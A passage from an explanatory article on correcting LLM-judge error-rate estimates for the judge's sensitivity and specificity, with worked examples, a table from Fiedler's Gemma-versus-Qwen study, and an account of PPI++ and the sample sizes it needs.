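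Without the correction, a scorer overstates low error rates and understates high ones. This scorer would report the correct rate when 20% of claims are wrong, but it would report a true rate of 40% as 35%. The difference between a good model and a bad one therefore looks smaller than it is.

The corrected error rate is sensitive to errors in the estimates used to calculate it. If the true false-alarm rate were 6.5% rather than 5%, every flag could be a false alarm and the corrected error rate would be zero. An error of that size would be quite ordinary when the false-alarm rate is estimated from 200 good claims labelled by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar, and the researchers corrected its totals for 65,704 pairs using 164 labelled ones. It misclassified 3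 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, or 3.2%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 9%. When the share of pairs reported as similar fell below 3.2%, the formula gave a negative number and the researchers set the result to zero.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and show that a corrected judge is more reliable than human labels alone only under some conditions, which the example above does not meet. To estimate the 2% error rate with a standard error of half a percentage point, the tester would need to label about 3,200 good claims to measure the false alarm rate. Labelling about 780 random claims and ignoring the scorer would be just as precise. If the scorer's specificity were 99.5%, the correction would need only about 300 good claims.

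When a scorer flags no defects, no formula can recover the true defect rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that reported no defects in a batch that contained some. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, so even a reported rate of 10% could mean that roughly 30% to 55% of the cases were defective.

### When false alarms depend on the source

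The correction fails in a more misleading way when the scorer's error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose again that the model gets 2% of claims wrong on both real and invented sources, and that the scorer catches 80% of those errors. But unfamiliar names cause it to wrongly flag 8% of correct claims about invented sources.

| | Real sources | Invented sources | Apparent gap |
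|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Flagged rate | 6.5% | 9.4% | 2.9 points |
| Corrected with the real-source specificity | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.9 points |
| Corrected with each type's own specificity | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |

In the raw scores, the model appears less faithful to invented worlds even though there is no difference. Using the same correction for both kinds of world makes this false gap larger, because the formula divides the gap by 0.75. The two judges that disagreed about the counterfactual penalty may have differed in this way. Sensitivity can also vary, for example when a judge lists a smaller share of the errors in a longer story.

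Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. He had LLM judges mark two models' answers to exam questions whose correct answers were known. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
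| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake worse. Separate corrections were too uncertain to be useful. The underlying problem was the judge. The correction formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. This value would be 0 if the judge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any error.

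PPI++, the only method in the table to get the direction right, starts from the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all texts − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

When the scorer is poor, λ is small, so the scorer does little harm but also helps little. In the 2% example, λ would be about 0.24, and using the scorer would reduce hand labelling by roughly 18%. Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

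Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, and drawing weaker conclusions when the quality looks poor or the difference looks large. A faithfulness test should do the same for each type of source. That takes more labelling than most studies do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 8%, a tester needs about 1,050 good claims from each type of source, and more if many of them come from the same texts.
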